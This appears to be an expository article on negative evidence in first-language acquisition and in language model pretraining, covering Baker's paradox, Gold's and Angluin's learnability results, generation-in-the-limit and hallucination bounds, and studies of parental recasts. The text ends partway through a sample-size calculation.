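# Implicit negative evidence in language acquisition and in language model pretraining

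## What negative evidence is, in a child's input and in training text

Negative evidence is information that a sentence is wrong. Positive evidence is the sentences that people do say. Both terms come from research on how children learn their first language. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether children get negative evidence and whether they could learn the language without it. More recently, researchers have used the terms in work on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models learn mostly from text in which nobody has marked the sentences as right or wrong.

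Children learning English hear pairs such as "The water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water". Some then change "The baby laughed" to "Mom laughed the baby", meaning that Mom made the baby laugh. Linguists call this error an overgeneralization, because the child has extended a pattern to a case that does not allow it. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) use this example to introduce a study of small language models, *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. Pinker (2004), in *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, quotes a recorded case from the psychologist Melissa Bowerman, "Don't giggle me". Children eventually stop making such errors, although adults rarely correct them systematically. The problem is to explain how children learn that these sentences are wrong and not just new, since they have never heard most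 of the good sentences of English either.

### Kinds of evidence

"The baby laughed" is positive evidence that "laugh" can appear without an object, but it doesn't show whether "laugh" can also take one. Negative evidence would settle that. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, defines it as information about which strings of words are not grammatical sentences. A child could get this information in quite different ways.

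Direct negative evidence is a response to the learner's own error. It is explicit when the adult says that something was wrong ("We don't say that") and implicit when the adult only behaves differently. The much-studied implicit case is the recast, in which the adult repeats the child's sentence with the error corrected. In an example from *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995), a child says "See ball" and the parent answers "See the ball". *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) explains how this could work as a correction. Because the two sentences mean the same but differ in form, the child infers that the adult is offering the proper form and that the error is where the sentences differ. A recast can also leave some errors uncorrected. In another of Morgan and colleagues' examples, the child says "Sun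 fall down" and the adult replies "The sun fall down?", which supplies the missing article but leaves the verb as it was.

Learners use indirect negative evidence when they infer that a form is wrong because it never appears where they would expect it. This requires no error and no reply. A child who has heard "laugh" many times, but never with an object like "the baby", might conclude that English does not allow "laughed the baby". The absence is stronger evidence when the word is more frequent. Wang and colleagues counted verbs in the English part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers that runs to about 5 million utterances. "Laugh" occurs as a verb 1,781 times and "sneeze" only 461 times, so a missing form is weaker evidence for "sneeze". Of the 1,781 uses of "laugh", 99 follow the pattern "made the baby laugh". Researchers disagree over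 whether the evidence against "laughed the baby" comes from those 99 uses, where the speaker chose another way to express the same meaning (preemption), or from every use of the verb in any other pattern (entrenchment).

The literature uses "implicit negative evidence" for two unrelated things. In *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Watkins (1987) uses it for parents' repetitions, expansions and clarification questions. In *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2009) use it for the absence of a sentence from what the learner hears. A child who listened but never spoke would get no such responses from parents, but would still get plenty of evidence from absence. From here on, "implicit" refers only to responses such as recasts, and "indirect" refers to evidence from absence.

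### Baker's paradox

The linguist C. L. Baker gave the puzzle its best-known form in 1979, and his main case was English verbs of giving and telling. *Baker's Paradox I* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, sets out the examples. English speakers can say "John told a story to Bill" or "John told Bill a story", and "John promised a car to Bill" or "John promised Bill a car". They also say "John donated a painting to the museum", but they reject "John donated the museum a painting", even though nobody teaches them to.

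The paradox depends on three facts. First, the pattern is productive, meaning that speakers extend it to verbs they have never heard in it, as they did when "fax him the instructions" was new. Second, it has exceptions that look arbitrary. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, point out that "tell" allows the pattern but its near-synonym "confess" does not, and that "kick" allows it but "carry" does not. Third, adults do not correct the child who gets an exception wrong. If any of these were false, there would be no paradox, because a child who never extended a pattern would have nothing to unlearn, exceptions that followed a rule could be learned with the rule, and a child who was corrected could learn the exceptions from the corrections.

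A child who treated every unheard form as ungrammatical would reject "donated the museum a painting", but would also reject nearly everything else, including most of what the child will say tomorrow. Pinker makes the same point with verb endings. Children never hear "goed" or "wugged" (from "wug", a word that experimenters made up), yet "wugged" is what they should say and do say. An explanation based on unheard forms therefore has to specify which absences the child keeps track of.

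Baker denied that children extend patterns so freely. According to Watkins, he separated benign errors from embarrassing ones. "Falled" is benign because the child will hear "fell", which replaces it. "Donated the museum a painting" is embarrassing because no irregular form exists to replace it, and Baker proposed that children are born with constraints that keep them from making such errors at all. But Bowerman's children did make them, saying "I said her no" and "Don't say me that, or you'll make me cry". Watkins judged Baker's solution untenable on this evidence, and nothing in the later work overturns that judgment.

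Pinker instead disputed that the exceptions are arbitrary. In the 1980s he proposed that a verb can enter the "told Bill a story" pattern if it has the stress pattern of native English words and its first object can come to possess the second. This allows "Mom made Phil the cake" but not "Mom stirred Phil the cake". He and Jess Gropen found that both adults and children preferred the pattern for nonsense verbs that met these conditions. Bowerman replied that "radioed" and "xeroxed" allow the pattern although they fail the conditions, and that "choose" does not allow it although it meets them. ("Choose me the ones that I can have" is another of her recorded errors.) Pinker still maintained in 2004 that criteria separate the two groups of verbs. Such criteria probably do narrow the problem, but as long as "kick" and "carry" behave differently for no evident reason, the child has to learn some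 of the exceptions word by word.

In the 1980s, researchers were more confident that children receive no corrections than the evidence justified. Morgan and colleagues list that evidence as a few anecdotes, a single 1970 study of explicit approval and disapproval, and the fact that nobody had shown what negative evidence in a child's input would look like.

Many people have used Baker's paradox to argue that grammar is innate, but its history is more mixed. According to Pinker, Martin Braine, a firm opponent of innate grammar, was the first to notice the lack of negative evidence, in 1971, whereas Noam Chomsky had assumed in 1965 that the child's input came sorted into sentences and nonsentences. Pinker adds that any learner needs some prior constraint on its guesses, because infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences. Gold's theorem, a mathematical result from 1967, makes part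 of this point precise for learners who get only correct examples.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

In 1987, Watkins separated four questions about negative evidence: whether it is available to children, whether they can use it, whether they do use it, and whether they need it. People on both sides of the debate have continued to treat an answer to one as an answer to another. John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz, for example, went directly from the first question to the last when they wrote in 1988 that if adults give children corrective feedback, many of the innate constraints that linguists had proposed would become unnecessary.

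Morgan and colleagues object that even if parents corrected every error, it would matter little unless children used the corrections. They say that to use a recast, a child first has to distinguish it from other replies, even though only its relation to the child's previous sentence makes it a recast. The child then has to take it as a correction. But parents also rephrase correct sentences. A child who says "He turned the light on" might hear "Yes, he turned on the light", and a child who took every rephrasing as a correction would reject grammatical sentences. Finally, the child has to work out which part of the grammar to change, and the recast provides only one more correct sentence as evidence.

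Each question requires different data. Transcripts can show whether parents respond differently to errors than to correct sentences. Showing that children use those responses requires tracking particular errors to see whether they become rarer after recasts. Showing that children need the responses is harder still, since a child might benefit from corrections and still have learned the same grammar without them. The question of need also matters most for theory because, as Marcus puts it, a child without negative evidence must have some internal means of unlearning errors.

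### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the sequence it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of what comes next. Training compares the prediction with the token that does come next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and over a text of $n$ tokens the average loss is

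$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Suppose the text runs "Mom made the baby laugh". If the model gave "laugh" a probability of one half after the first four words, the loss at that point is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the loss falls a little, and moves on. The models of Wang and colleagues are small enough to picture. Each has 115 million parameters and a vocabulary of 37,482 words, and goes three times through the 26 million words of English CHILDES. Commercial models go through trillions of tokens.

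This first and largest stage is pretraining. Finetuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of texts, often with the same loss. Developers also train models on ratings of the models' answers. A low rating is much like direct negative evidence, since it responds to something the model produced. Pretraining has no such feedback. Its loss penalizes predictions only for differing from how the text continued.

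What is missing from the input can still affect learning. The probabilities of all possible continuations at each point add up to one, so whatever raises the probability of "laugh" lowers that of the others. More generally, Hsu and Griffiths explain that a learner that estimates how likely each sentence is can treat a sentence's absence as weak evidence against it, whereas a learner that only sorts sentences by their labels cannot. A language model in pretraining is the first kind of learner. However, training also lowers the probability of grammatical sentences that happen to be rare, which is Baker's paradox expressed in probabilities.

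### Grammatical sentences and true claims

Learning which sentences are grammatical is separate from learning which claims are true, and feedback on one can mislead a learner about the other. "Mom laughed the baby" is ungrammatical but may be an accurate report, while "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is grammatical but false. Morgan and colleagues print an exchange in which a child says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and the adult answers "That's right", confirming the claim without correcting the grammar.

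Usage is a fairly good guide to what is grammatical. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), which applies terms from child language research to language models, follows Lisa Pearl and Benjamin Mis in defining direct positive evidence by the assumption that what speakers use is grammatical. We can't similarly assume that what people write is true, because they make mistakes, lie, write novels, and repeat false claims in order to deny them. A popular myth may appear in print thousands of times, often in pages that debunk it. The absence of a claim is also poor evidence that it is false, because hardly anyone writes down obvious truths, such as that a shoe weighs less than a house. Learning what is true therefore seems to require negative evidence more than learning grammar does.

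Written text contains a good deal of explicit negative evidence. A page of popular misconceptions might state that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and add, "This is false." A text that states a claim and labels it false is a refutation. To a human reader, a refutation is as explicit as negative evidence can be, but it is not direct in the sense that applies to children, because it corrects someone else's error.

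In pretraining, a statement that a claim is false has no special status. Hsu and Griffiths built a learner that receives a separate value with every sentence, +1 for grammatical and −1 for ungrammatical, and has to predict that value. Pretraining supplies no such value for truth. "This is false" is three or four more tokens to predict, and they count toward the loss in the same way as the words of the claim. Training on a page that states a misconception and then refutes it makes the refutation more probable after the claim, but it also makes the words of the claim more probable in that context. A model could lower its loss on such a page by learning that the Great Wall cannot be seen from the Moon. It could also lower its loss by learning how pages of misconceptions usually go, and still produce the myth when a question about the Great Wall comes up elsewhere.

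## What can be learned from correct examples alone

Gold's theorem shows that for some quite simple collections of languages, no learner that hears only correct sentences can always work out which language it is hearing, even with unlimited time and memory. Linguists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over what this means for children. Computer scientists have recently proved similar results about language models, with true statements in place of grammatical sentences.

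### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of strings, such as all its grammatical sentences. The learner receives a text, an endless sequence of sentences from the target language. The sentences can come in any order and repeat any number of times, as long as each sentence of the language appears at least once. After each one, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, although it may never know that it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in the class from every possible text.

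Learnability is a property of classes of languages, not of single languages, and it depends on how the languages in a class overlap. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses that language. He lists several well-known authors who missed this and thought Gold had shown that complicated grammars are unlearnable.

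With a one-letter alphabet, the possible strings are a, aa, aaa and so on. Let $L_n$ contain the first $n$ strings, so that $L_1$ contains only a and $L_2$ contains a and aa, and let $L_\infty$ contain all of them. A cautious learner that always guesses exactly the set of strings it has heard will identify every $L_n$, but on $L_\infty$ it will keep changing its guess forever. A learner that guesses $L_\infty$ from the start is wrong about every $L_n$. If the cautious learner switches to guessing $L_\infty$ after hearing a thousand different strings, it fails on $L_{1000}$.

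No other rule does better, because every learner fails on some text. Such a text can be built in stages. It repeats the string a until the learner guesses $L_1$, then repeats a and aa until the learner guesses $L_2$, then adds aaa, and so on. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, the text repeats the same strings forever, which makes it a complete text for a finite language that the learner never identifies. If the learner passes every stage, the text contains every string of $L_\infty$, and the learner fails to identify $L_\infty$ because it changes its guess infinitely often.

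The same construction works for any class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, since the text can add that language's strings one at a time. The regular languages, among the simplest that computer scientists study, form such a class. So do the context-free languages, a larger class that linguists have used as a first approximation to human grammar.

Gold also considered a learner with the most complete form of negative evidence, an informant who presents every possible string and marks whether it belongs to the language. In the example, the learner can now guess $L_\infty$ until it sees a string marked as wrong, and from then on guess the set of strings marked as right. If the target is $L_3$, the informant must eventually mark aaaa as wrong, and after that the sequence can't be continued as one for $L_4$. More generally, the learner can go down a list of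 all the languages in the class and guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. This works because each wrong language differs from the target on some string, and the learner eventually sees the label for that string. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant makes even the context-sensitive languages learnable, a larger class than the context-free languages, while a text is not enough for the regular languages.

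### Angluin's condition

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed exactly which classes of languages can be learned from a text. Every language $L$ in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite set $T$ of strings from $L$ such that no language in the class both contains $T$ and is a proper subset of $L$. There must also be a procedure that lists the strings of each tell-tale. Once the learner has heard all of $T$, it can safely guess $L$. If the guess is wrong, the target language is not a proper subset of $L$, so a string from outside $L$ will eventually appear and refute the guess. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys this result and later work.

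The finite languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$ meet the condition if $L_\infty$ is left out. The string aaa is a tell-tale for $L_3$, because every language in the class that contains aaa also contains the rest of $L_3$. The learner only has to keep track of the longest string so far. $L_\infty$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings also fits inside the smaller language $L_m$, where $m$ is the length of the longest string in the set.

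Lange and colleagues mention another learnable class that is closer to Baker's problem. Each of its languages contains every string of a's except one. The learner can guess that the missing string is the shortest one it has not yet heard. All the shorter strings eventually turn up, so the guess settles on the right one. This learner relies entirely on indirect negative evidence. But the class becomes unlearnable if it also includes the language with no string missing, because any finite sample from that language also fits a language whose missing string is longer than any in the sample. The learner's success therefore depends on knowing in advance that exactly one string is missing.

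Angluin's general learner can also recover from overgeneralization without correction. As it receives strings, it computes more of each candidate language's tell-tale. It guesses the first candidate on its list that contains every string received so far and whose tell-tale, as far as it has been computed, has already appeared. It may therefore guess a language that is too large and abandon it later, when it computes another string of the tell-tale that has not appeared. Lange and colleagues report that some learnable classes can be learned only by learners that sometimes overgeneralize. Baker's proposal that children never make the embarrassing errors was therefore stronger than the mathematics required.

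### Does the theorem support innate grammar?

As Johnson reconstructs it, the argument from Gold's theorem to innate grammar starts with the premise that a child with no built-in limits on possible languages would face a class of languages that can't be learned without negative evidence. Children don't have negative evidence, yet they learn their languages, so there must be limits on which languages they consider. Children need these limits so early, and the limits seem so complicated, that the limits can hardly have been learned. Clark and Lappin (2011), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, give a more general version, whose crucial premise is that no general-purpose method could learn a natural language from what children hear. Some linguists and psychologists have cited Gold for that premise.

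The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that children do get a kind of negative evidence. If they predict what adults will say next, every failed prediction counts against the rule that produced it. Johnson answers that the theorem still holds, because it covers every possible learner, including the kind Prinz describes. Indirect negative evidence is enough to learn the languages with exactly one gap, but it cannot make the class of $L_1, L_2, \dots$ and $L_\infty$ learnable. It may well be enough for a child who needs to correct an overgeneralization, which is a different problem from Gold's.

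Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a learner must identify the language exactly from every text, with no deadline. In the sense that applies to children, almost any normal child, in almost any normal surroundings, acquires the language or something very close to it by about the age of five, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. Neither sense implies the other. With a fixed deadline, even a class of two overlapping languages becomes unlearnable in Gold's framework, because a text can contain only the sentences they share until the deadline has passed. But if we exclude abnormal texts, Gold's proof fails. It depends on a text fitted to the learner's guesses, which omits aa until the learner has settled on $L_1$, and parents don't talk that way. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's, which implies that no accurate calculator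 can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no problems for calculators in practice.

Gold's theorem also does not specify where the learner's limits come from. They could come from anything, including general learning habits unrelated to language, so the theorem does not support the claim that they are an innate grammar.

### Sentences drawn at random

If speakers do not choose their sentences to mislead the learner, it is natural to assume that sentences come at random, each with some fixed probability. Horning made this assumption in his Stanford dissertation, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969). He attached probabilities to the rules of context-free grammars and gave every grammar a prior probability, which the learner updates by Bayes' theorem as sentences arrive. He accepted that no finite sample can prove a grammar correct, and aimed instead to bring the probability of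 settling on a correct grammar as close to 1 as we like.

Suppose that speakers of $L_\infty$ say a half of the time, aa a quarter of the time, aaa an eighth of the time, and so on. Hearing the sentence a twenty times in a row then has a probability of about one in a million under $L_\infty$, but is certain under $L_1$. A learner who hears this has good reason to prefer $L_1$, the smaller language (psychologists call this preference the size principle). The deceptive text from Gold's proof is still possible, but the learner can expect never to meet it.

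Horning's method was limited to context-free grammars, which he doubted were adequate for natural languages. In *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), Chater and Vitányi dropped that limit, assuming only that the input comes from some computer program that receives random coin flips. Their ideal learner looks for the shortest program that reproduces everything it has heard, and uses that program to predict what comes next. Ray Solomonoff had proved in 1978 that the expected squared errors of such predictions add up to a finite total over an endless input, so the errors must shrink toward zero. Chater and Vitányi infer that the learner can also learn to judge grammaticality, by rejecting sentences to which it gives no probability, although this result assumes input without mistakes. They also prove that the learner gives up grammars that allow too much, because the continued absence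 of the extra sentences is evidence against those grammars. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, review these results together with similar ones about producing sentences and matching them to meanings.

Chater and Vitányi are cautious about applying their results to children, because their learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out and may use as much input as it needs. Their proofs show that correct sentences contain the information, but leave open whether a child could extract it from a few million of them.

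*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, objects that the ideal learner succeeds only because Chater and Vitányi narrowed the range of texts it must handle, and that even then it does not make learning feasible. The point about feasibility is right, and Chater and Vitányi concede it. But narrowing the range of texts seems harmless, because negative results in this field often depend on unnatural texts designed to mislead, as *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) notes.

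Randomness alone would not be enough. If a speaker of $L_\infty$ might say $a$ with a probability arbitrarily close to one, the learner can infer very little from twenty $a$'s in a row. Horning's learner does well because it is given the probabilities that go with each grammar, and Chater and Vitányi's does well because its sentences must come from a computable source.

### Generating without identifying

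Language models produce sentences but don't have to identify the language they have learned. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's setting, including its worst-case texts, and changes only the task. After each sentence, the algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target language. It gets no feedback on whether they do. The target comes from a countable list of languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), each language is infinite, and the algorithm can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list. The paper proves that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every such list.

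One of their examples uses numbers in place of sentences. Each language is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers, which either has a first number and continues upward forever or extends forever in both directions. No learner can identify these languages in the limit. A text can present 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up", then add −1 and continue upward until it guesses "everything from −1 up", and so on down. Generating new members is easier. An algorithm can take the largest number so far, $y$, and any smaller one, $x$, and output $y + (y - x)$. The gap between $x$ and $y$ is a multiple of the spacing, so the output belongs to the language, and it is new because it is larger than any number so far. The algorithm needs only two different numbers to start, and it works whether or not the sequence has a beginning.

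With an arbitrary list of languages, a learner that generates from the first one that fits everything heard can get stuck on a language that is too large, since no correct sentence will ever contradict it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this. From the languages that fit, their algorithm forms a chain in which each language lies inside the one before it. It generates from the last language in the chain, and considers more of the list as more sentences arrive. Eventually the target joins the chain. Every language after it is then a subset of the target, so any string generated from one of them belongs to the target too.

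The algorithm can lose breadth, because it may generate from ever smaller parts of the target, just as the rule for number sequences never outputs a number below the largest it has heard. If we also require the algorithm to be able to produce every string of the target and nothing else, Gold's construction again produces a text on which it fails. The text presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm's range is exactly the numbers from 0 up. It then adds −1 and continues upward until the range is exactly the numbers from −1 up, and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If the range always catches up, the text includes all the whole numbers, but the range keeps returning to only some of them.

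Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a model had to lose breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, settled the question for a large family of language models, according to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). For many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

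### Detecting false statements

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the strings in these theorems as statements, and each language on the list as the set of statements true in one possible world. A model hallucinates if it produces any statement outside the true set. A detector sees true statements one by one, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually give the right verdict on whether the model hallucinates. They assume a countable list of worlds, training data without errors, and no limit on computation. They prove that a detector exists for a class of worlds exactly when the class is identifiable in Gold's sense, so most classes have no detector.

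A learner that has identified the true world can detect hallucinations by searching all possible statements for one that the model produces and that is false in that world. Conversely, a learner with a hallucination detector can identify the true world by running the detector on each candidate world as if that world were a model's output. The learner rejects a candidate that leaves out a true statement when that statement appears among the examples, and one that contains extra statements when the detector reports a hallucination. From some point on, the first candidate that passes both tests is the true world.

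With labelled errors, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector waits for a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce, and if the model hallucinates, one eventually arrives. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert labels are essential and that this explains why training on human feedback works so well. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, because their informant eventually labels every possible statement and the detector only has to look up the answer, whereas human raters label a tiny fraction of what a model might say. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it could cope with wrong ones. The negative result also uses a standard as strict as Gold's. A model counts as hallucinating if it produces a single false statement among any number of true ones, and the theorem does not rule out a detector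 that catches nearly all errors. The reliance on worst-case text is less of a weakness here than in the argument about children, because Karbasi and colleagues say their results carry over to randomly drawn data.

### Errors in generating and errors in judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, dispense with the limit and bound the rate of errors in a model after pretraining. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then use the model as a judge. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The test for this judge consists half of valid strings, drawn as in the training text, and half of errors picked evenly at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$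 is the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability $\mathrm{err}$ that the model generates an error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the strings it accepts and the total probability of those strings in the training text.

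The bound follows from adding the judge's two kinds of mistake. Twice its error rate is the fraction of errors it accepts plus the probability, in the training text, of the valid strings it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the fraction of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The probability of the rejected valid strings in the training text is within $\delta$ of the model's total probability for all rejected strings. Rejected valid strings contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that total, since each has a model probability of $1/|E|$ or less, and the rest is the probability that the model generates a rejected error.

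Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to questions and answers, with $|V|$ replaced by the largest number of valid answers to any question and $|E|$ by the smallest number of wrong ones. Take a model that answers questions about the birthdays of 100 people. It knows 80 of them, and for the other 20 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that the training text always gives the date. For the 20 unknown people, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right ones. It therefore gets a fifth of the valid half of the test wrong and none of the other half, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 0.1$. The model gives the answers it accepts a total probability of 0.8, and so does the training text, so $\delta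 = 0$. The bound is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2(0.1) - \frac{2}{364} - 0 \;\approx\; 0.1945$$

The true rate is 20/100 × 364/365, or about 0.1995, so in this case the bound is nearly exact.

If the model instead answered "I don't know" about the 20 people, it would make no errors. But it would give a total probability of 1 to the answers it accepts, where the training text gives them 0.8. That makes $\delta = 0.2$, and the bound falls below zero. A model can thus avoid errors by departing from the distribution of its training text. Pretraining tends to reduce such departures because, as Kalai and colleagues show, whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted strings up or down would reduce the loss. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that fit their training text in this way, and that a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise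 said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could move a model toward this behavior, but they argue that most benchmarks discourage it by giving no credit for "I don't know".

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they also estimate how much a model will not know, using the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data. If that share is 20 percent, the model should err on roughly 20 percent of such questions. The exact theorem subtracts $2/364$, $\delta$ and a term for chance variation, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With a hundred million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent for a calibrated model. With ten thousand, the chance term alone is about 0.9, so the theorem does not guarantee any errors.

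Labelled errors would help much less when a model has never seen a fact, such as someone's birthday, than they would in Gold's setting. Gold's learner fails because correct examples can never rule out a language that is too large, which a single labelled error can do. Telling the model that the birthday is not 7 March still leaves 364 possible dates.

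## Whether parents correct grammatical errors and whether children use it

Gold's informant labels every sentence as right or wrong. For a child, the informant would have to be a parent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner supposed in 1957 that parents do something similar, at first accepting anything that vaguely resembles speech and later insisting on closer approximations. Noam Chomsky replied two years later that he could find no support for this. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined transcripts of real families to see whether parents correct their children's grammar.

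### Parents' approval follows truth

Brown and Hanlon used recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They tested two ways parents might favor grammatical speech. Parents might approve of well-formed sentences ("That's right") more often than ill-formed ones. Or they might understand well-formed sentences better, in which case children would feel some pressure to speak properly even if nobody corrected them. To measure understanding, Brown and Hanlon took the children's questions and negative sentences and counted the replies that showed the parent had misunderstood or not understood at all.

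Brown and Hanlon found that parents approved of ill-formed sentences as readily as well-formed ones and misunderstood both about equally often. Their approval depended mostly on whether what the child said was true. Brown and Hanlon thought it slightly paradoxical that children raised this way become adults who speak very grammatically but not especially truthfully.

Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, found the same pattern in four other families. When two-year-old Alex said "orange juice", his mother answered "No. That one's not orange." Every explicit approval or correction in their recordings concerned meaning or truth, except praise for saying "please". Explicit corrections followed only about 3 percent of the children's utterances and were at least as common after well-formed utterances as after ill-formed ones. A child who treated "no" as a comment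 on grammar would therefore learn nothing useful from it and might learn something false.

### Repetitions, recasts and requests for clarification

Demetras and colleagues thought Brown and Hanlon's measures were too narrow. The first covered only explicit approval and disapproval, the second covered only questions and negatives, and both stopped at the parent's first reply. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman had already repeated the study in 1984 with 40 mother-child pairs. They confirmed the result for explicit approval and also counted how often mothers repeated what the child had said, with or without changes. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones, but mothers of three- and four-year-olds did not.

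Demetras and colleagues then divided the mothers' replies into repetitions, clarification questions and "move-ons", which continue the conversation without questioning or repeating what the child said. They argued that two-year-olds know little grammar but already expect their words to have an effect, so any reply that holds up the conversation can feel like a failure to them. On this view, a clarification question is implicit negative feedback that a child can recognize without comparing two sentences.

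In the study by Demetras and colleagues, about half of the mothers' replies were move-ons and about a quarter were clarification questions. All four mothers mostly moved on after well-formed utterances, and three of the four mostly asked for clarification after ill-formed ones. The recordings were short, 30 to 45 minutes each, and the category "ill-formed" included mispronunciations and unfinished sentences as well as grammatical errors. The children would therefore have had to work out which kind of problem had caused each question. A two-year-old probably can't do this, since six adult judges with a transcript could not agree, except about mispronunciations. For example, when Ben said "hat" and his mother asked "She has a hat on?", she might have missed his point, the word's meaning or its role in the sentence.

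A recast is more specific, since it contains the corrected form. But researchers disagree widely about how often parents give one. Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024), in *Of Mouses and Mans*, a study of plurals such as "mice", compare several of the earlier counts. Together with those of Morgan and colleagues, who went back to Adam, Eve and Sarah, they give the following range:

| Study | Response counted | Share of errors that received it |
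|---|---|---|
| Bohannon and Stanowicz (1988) | Recasts | 15% |
| Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (1984) | All repetitions, two-year-olds | 21% |
| Morgan and colleagues | Recasts of missing articles | 35–41% |
| Morgan and colleagues | Recasts of malformed questions | 6–26% |
| Chouinard and Clark (2003) | Reformulations | Almost half |

Reported rates differ partly because studies count different kinds of reply. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, for example, included exact repetitions, which correct nothing. Rates also depend on the type of error. Morgan and colleagues point out that missing articles are very common and that parents recast them unusually often, so parents must hardly ever recast some other errors. Adam's parents supplied the missing article in about 35 percent of their replies to such errors, but they corrected only 8 percent of his malformed "what" and "where" questions.

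To learn from rephrasing, a child needs to know how often parents rephrase correct sentences as well as errors, because equal rates would carry no information. Chouinard and Clark followed five children, three learning English and two learning French, and found that parents reformulated errors more often than they repeated correct sentences. This shows that parents treat the two differently, but a child would need to compare rephrased errors with rephrased correct sentences. That comparison is impossible for recasts in the strict sense, because a reply counts as a recast only if the child's sentence contained an error. Researchers can identify recasts because they know English grammar, which the child is still learning.

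### What noisy feedback is worth

In 1993 Marcus asked how a child could use a parental response that follows errors only somewhat more often than it follows correct sentences. He called such responses noisy feedback, and calculated that a child would have to say exactly the same sentence at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

If the mothers who repeated 21 percent of their two-year-olds' errors also repeated 12 percent of the correct sentences, a repetition is 1.75 times as likely after an error as after a correct sentence (0.21/0.12). A reply without a repetition is about 0.9 times as likely after an error (0.79/0.88), so it is weak evidence that the sentence was correct. About four errors in five receive no repetition, so most replies to ungrammatical sentences are weak evidence that those sentences are grammatical.

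Now suppose that the child says one sentence $n$ times, counts how often the mother repeats it, and then decides. If $p$ is the rate of repetition after errors and $q$ the rate after correct sentences, the count will vary around $pn$ for an ungrammatical sentence and around $qn$ for a grammatical one. To be wrong only one time in a hundred in either direction, the child needs a cutoff that lies 2.33 standard deviations from both averages. This requires

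$$n \approx \left(2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}+\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p-q}\right)^2 = \left(2.33 \times \frac{0.407+0.325}{0.09}\right)^2 \approx 360$$

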